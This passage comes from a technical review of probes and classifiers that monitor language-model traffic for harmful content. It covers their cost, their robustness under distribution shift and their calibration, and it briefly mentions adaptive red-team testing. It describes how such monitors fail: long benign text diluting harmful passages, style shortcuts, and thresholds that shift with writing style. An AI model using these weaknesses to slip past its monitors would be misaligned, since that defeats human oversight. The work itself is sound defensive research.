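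In 2025 Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, looked for cheaper designs that reuse what the guarded model has already computed. They trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. For comparison, they trained separate language models that cost 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the guarded model. They measured detection at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%:

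| Design | Cost, as a share of the guarded model | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | about 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe on each token, with a moving average | about 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Final layer retrained | about 4.25% | About as good as the 25% classifier |

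The costs marked "about" are illustrative because the true values depend on confidential details of the models. All the probes used logistic regression, so the study doesn't show how likelihood-based probes would have done.

A cheap classifier can also decide which inputs an expensive one needs to check. If the first stage costs C₁, the second costs C₂, and a share f of harmless inputs goes on to the second, the average cost is

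C = C₁ + f C₂

The formula leaves out harmful inputs, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume are a negligible share of traffic. If the probe uses 0.1% of the guarded model's compute, the second stage uses 25%, and f is 5%, the total is 1.35%. In their experiments, the best first stages cut the largest classifier's compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this kind of cascade back to a 2001 object detector, which rejected most candidates with a fast first layer.

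Part of the test data behind these results came from people who were attacking other models and had no access to these classifiers. Attackers who target a probe directly might do better, partly because the probe depends on the model under attack. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore recommended adaptive testing before anyone relied on their figures.

The 2026 system went through such testing. Its probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's log-odds and the language model's, with 55% of the weight on the probe. During a month running alongside a live product, the system flagged 0.05% of traffic. It needed 3.5% as much computation as the older combination of input and output classifiers.

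The gain in robustness is less certain than the saving. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier cascade without a probe. At the earlier rate, they would have found about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one is weak evidence of improvement. The result suggests that adding a probe didn't make the whole system much easier to break, but it doesn't show how robust the probe is on its own.

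### Likelihood-based probes

A likelihood-based probe models the distribution of activations h for each label. LDA, the method from the artificial experiments, fits one Gaussian to the activations from harmful inputs (mean μ₁) and another to those from harmless inputs (mean μ₀).

If the activations vary independently and equally in every direction, LDA reduces to a probe whose weights are the difference between the two class means. Logistic-regression probes are discriminative.

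All three probes take the same amount of compute to run. The activations come from one pass through the guarded model, which runs without the label, so there is no need for an extra pass per label. But these probes model the input more narrowly, estimating p(h|y) rather than the probability of the text itself, so results for label-first language models may not apply to them.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to separate true from false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and tested them on statements with other topics and sentence structures. Difference-of-means probes were about as accurate as logistic regression on language models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but less accurate at 7 billion. They used the LDA version only on data like the training data, so their experiment doesn't compare LDA with logistic regression under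 distribution shift.

They also tested whether each probe had found a direction that the language model uses. Adding the difference-of-means direction to the activations changed the model's verdicts more than adding the logistic-regression direction in seven of eight conditions. In one condition, the difference-of-means direction moved verdicts on false statements 77% of the way towards those on true statements, compared with 13% for logistic regression. Finding a direction that changes verdicts is useful for understanding or steering a model, but a monitor only has to classify well, and the two kinds of probe had similar accuracy on those statements.

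Later work suggests that the two likelihood-based probes, LDA and the difference of means, aren't interchangeable. On familiar data, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports an average AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.928 for logistic regression, 0.920 for regularised LDA and 0.834 for the difference of means. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), LDA again did about as well as logistic regression. LDA beat the difference of means by only 0.002 in 54 easy cases but by 0.117 in 22 hard ones.

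Marks and Tegmark explain the similarity between LDA and logistic regression mathematically, proving that both find the same direction if data are unlimited and the covariance is the same under both labels. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) predicted how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the new data. LDA and logistic regression worked almost equally well as the second probe, but a difference of means gave much worse predictions.

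The most direct test of all three under shift comes from Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They trained probes to tell whether a language model had answered trivia questions correctly, then tested them on two other question sets. The table gives AUROC on the new questions:

| Language model and test set | Logistic regression | LDA | Difference of means | Small neural network |
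|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, HaluEval | 0.667 | 0.703 | 0.616 | 0.745 |
| Gemma, PopQA | not significant | 0.558 | not significant | 0.653 |
| Llama, HaluEval | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.597 | 0.710 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.649 | 0.661 | 0.589 | 0.678 |
| Qwen, HaluEval | 0.612 | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.678 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.591 | 0.595 | 0.672 | 0.573 |

LDA beat logistic regression in five of the six tests, but probably not because it is more robust. It already led by 0.03 to 0.04 on validation data from the original question set, and its lead was no larger on the new questions. A shortage of data can't explain the lead, because with at least 280 training examples per dimension, logistic regression should do about as well as LDA or better. Poor training settings for logistic regression may explain it. The small neural network, which is discriminative, did best in five of the six tests.

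Results on writing style are slightly more favourable to the difference of means. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on medical questions and answers in textbook prose. They tested the probes on facts left out of training, in textbook prose and rewritten as patients' questions, clinical notes and casual messages. AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 for logistic regression and 0.075 for the difference of means. On clinical notes, the hardest style, the difference of means scored 0.070 higher than logistic regression. Mishra and colleagues suggest that logistic regression had fitted the textbook style too closely, which is plausible with only 800 training examples. However, each test had only 200 examples, which gives an AUROC near 0.75 a margin of error of about 0.06.

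Changing the training data helped more than changing the probe. When Mishra and colleagues trained logistic regression on all four styles, it gained 0.061 on the three non-textbook ones. Bhandari and colleagues changed the labels to remove shortcuts. They added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. Every answer appeared with both words, so its length or style alone could not predict the label. Compared with ordinary correct-or-incorrect labels, this improved the neural-network probe in five of the six tests, by as much as 0.11. The two versions also read activations at different tokens, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

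No choice of probe solved the larger problem, which is that probes do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. Mishra and colleagues' logistic-regression probe lost 0.21 on a different set of medical exam questions, and changing the format of those questions did not help. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that the best AUROC of probes for detecting intent fell from 0.998 to 0.918 on datasets left out of training, and concludes that the probes had learned a mixture of intent and surface features of the datasets.

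Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe can be valuable in combination with another classifier because it makes different mistakes. LDA would be a poor choice to pair with a logistic-regression probe, since the two behave so similarly. A difference-of-means probe might add more, but that would need testing on harmful inputs.

### Extra passes and long texts

A label-first language model needs much more compute than a probe. It runs once per label, so a classifier that would add 25% to the guarded model's compute in a single pass adds 50% with two labels and 275% with eleven (ten categories of harm and one harmless category). A discriminative model can have a separate output for each category and still run once. A label-first model also can't reuse the guarded model's activations, because the label token comes before the text and affects every activation after it.

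A generative classifier's scores are less reliable on long texts because small errors on each token add up. Suppose a harmless 20,000-token transcript has a style that makes each token 0.001 nats more likely under "harmful" than under "harmless". These differences sum to 20 nats, so the classifier would assign a probability above 99.99% that the transcript is harmful, even if only 1 input in 10,000 is.

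The same sum can also make the classifier miss a harmful passage. If 30 tokens each provide 0.5 nats of evidence for "harmful", they add up to 15 nats. If the other 20,000 tokens in the transcript each provide just 0.001 nats for "harmless", they add up to 20 nats and outweigh the passage. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens makes the classifier less overconfident, but the result still favors "harmless".

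Discriminative probes have this second problem too if they average over the whole text. It explains why the average-token probe in the cost table did so badly. The better version computes a probability sₜ for each token, then updates a moving average:

mₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 mₜ₋₁

The final score is the highest value that the moving average m reaches. Suppose the probe gives 0.1 to almost every token of a 10,000-token prompt and 0.9 to a passage of 20 tokens. The moving average reaches 0.8 after three tokens of the passage and then approaches 0.9. Averaging the activations over the whole prompt would leave the score at about 0.1.

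The 2026 system averages the log-odds over 16 tokens during training, so that a single unusual token can't cause an alarm. A label-first classifier could similarly add up its evidence over short windows and use the highest total. This would limit both problems, but longer texts contain more windows and so more chances for a false alarm, so the developer would have to set the alarm threshold on texts of realistic length.

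### When one input in 10,000 is harmful

Safety classifiers are often trained on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, as in the 2025 cost study. If 1 input in 10,000 is harmful in deployment, the prior log-odds are ln(0.0001/0.9999), or about −9.2. Such a classifier might give an input a 99% probability of being harmful, which is +4.6 in log-odds. Adding −9.2 to correct for the base rate gives −4.6, or about 1%. The classifier would have to output 99.99% for the corrected probability to reach 50%.

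This correction is equally easy for both families. The developer subtracts 9.2 from b for a logistic-regression probe, or puts the new prior into Bayes' rule for LDA or a label-first language model.

Developers can often avoid estimating the prior by choosing a threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Subtracting the same number from every score wouldn't change which inputs a threshold chosen this way catches.

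The prior, meaning the share of inputs that are harmful, still affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. If 100 of a million inputs are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of harmful inputs and flags 0.05% of harmless ones raises 95 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. Only about 16% of the flagged inputs are harmful, which matters if an alarm leads to a warning or a suspended account.

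Knowing the prior also helps when it differs between groups of users. An input with 6 nats of evidence for harm has a 4% probability of being harmful if it comes from a group in which 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, and an 80% probability if 1 in 100 is. A single threshold on the uncorrected score would treat both cases the same.

All of this only works if scores mean the same thing when the inputs change. Mishra and colleagues found that the probabilities from their logistic-regression probes were off by an average of 0.34. Refitting the scores on held-out data reduced the error to 0.135, still well above the 0.05 that people usually consider acceptable. For one language model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. *Latent Undertow* reports a similar problem with non-linear probes, which ranked inputs well within each dataset but gave scores that weren't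 comparable between datasets. A label-first classifier might not avoid this, since the calibration results on text favoured a discriminative encoder.

A developer should check the false-alarm rate separately for each language, style and product, because even with a correct prior, the score can shift by several nats when people write differently.

### Too few harmful examples

A developer usually has plenty of harmless text but little real text from people attempting serious harm. To fill this gap, Sharma and colleagues wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of both, and varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them. They also added harmless prompts and responses from other sources.

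Synthetic examples are particularly risky for a classifier that models the whole text. If the harmful examples come from a language model and the harmless ones from people, the generator's style becomes evidence of harm. A discriminative classifier can also learn this shortcut, but a label-first model has to learn it to predict the words. Generating harmless examples in the same way, as Sharma and colleagues did, makes the style weaker evidence of harm.

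In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers, using different numbers of positive examples. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negative examples raised AUROC by about 0.05 compared with using equal numbers of each. With 50 or more positives, this advantage nearly vanished. Doubling the positives with synthetic spam helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. Using synthetic spam to increase the positives ten or twenty times reduced performance, and they suggest that the probes had started to overfit to the style of the generated text.

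They did not test LDA, which has an obvious way to use extra harmless data. If both labels have the same covariance, a developer can estimate it almost entirely from harmless examples, and only the mean μ₁ requires harmful ones. Suppose there are d dimensions, k harmful examples and unlimited harmless ones, and the best possible direction separates the labels by z standard deviations. The error in the estimated mean then reduces the separation to approximately

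z² / √(z² + d/k)

With d = 4,096 and z = 5, one harmful example gives an AUROC of about 0.61, ten give 0.80 and a hundred give 0.99. These figures come from an idealised calculation for familiar data. If the examples all come from one source, their average will also include whatever is peculiar to that source.

Training on examples of a related kind of harm can also help. Martin and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer a classification question with a single token, "1" or "0", and used P(1) / (P(1) + P(0)) as the score. They trained one model to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then asked it whether AI agents had done anything dangerous that nobody had requested. Its improvement was 75% as large as that of a model trained directly on that task. When some examples of the target task were available, adding cyberattack examples still helped at a ratio of 14 to 1.

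Single-token training on cyberattacks also helped an 8-billion-parameter model when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Its AUROC in that setting rose from 0.84 to 0.94, although the training included no reasoning.

But the training also taught some models to ignore the question. A model trained only to detect cyberattacks began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, even though the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. Martin and Roger call this "overflowing". They call a second failure "sticking". A model trained on harmful requests was asked whether the user was French, but it still answered "yes" to the kinds of harm from training. The original model had answered correctly. They relate both failures to shortcut learning. If the question never changes during training, the model can do well without using it.

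Training the model on general instructions after classification largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. Mixing the two kinds of data worked less well, because each classification example trains the model on one token, while an instruction example trains it on thousands. In one experiment, the mix had about 3,000 classification tokens and 800 million instruction tokens, so the classification examples had little influence. Training on classification first preserved most of the benefit.

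A likelihood-based classifier is less flexible as it stands. It has learned what texts look like under a fixed set of labels, so a new policy requires new examples, or at least a written description of the label to put before the text. For a developer whose rules change often, that may be a larger disadvantage than the second pass.
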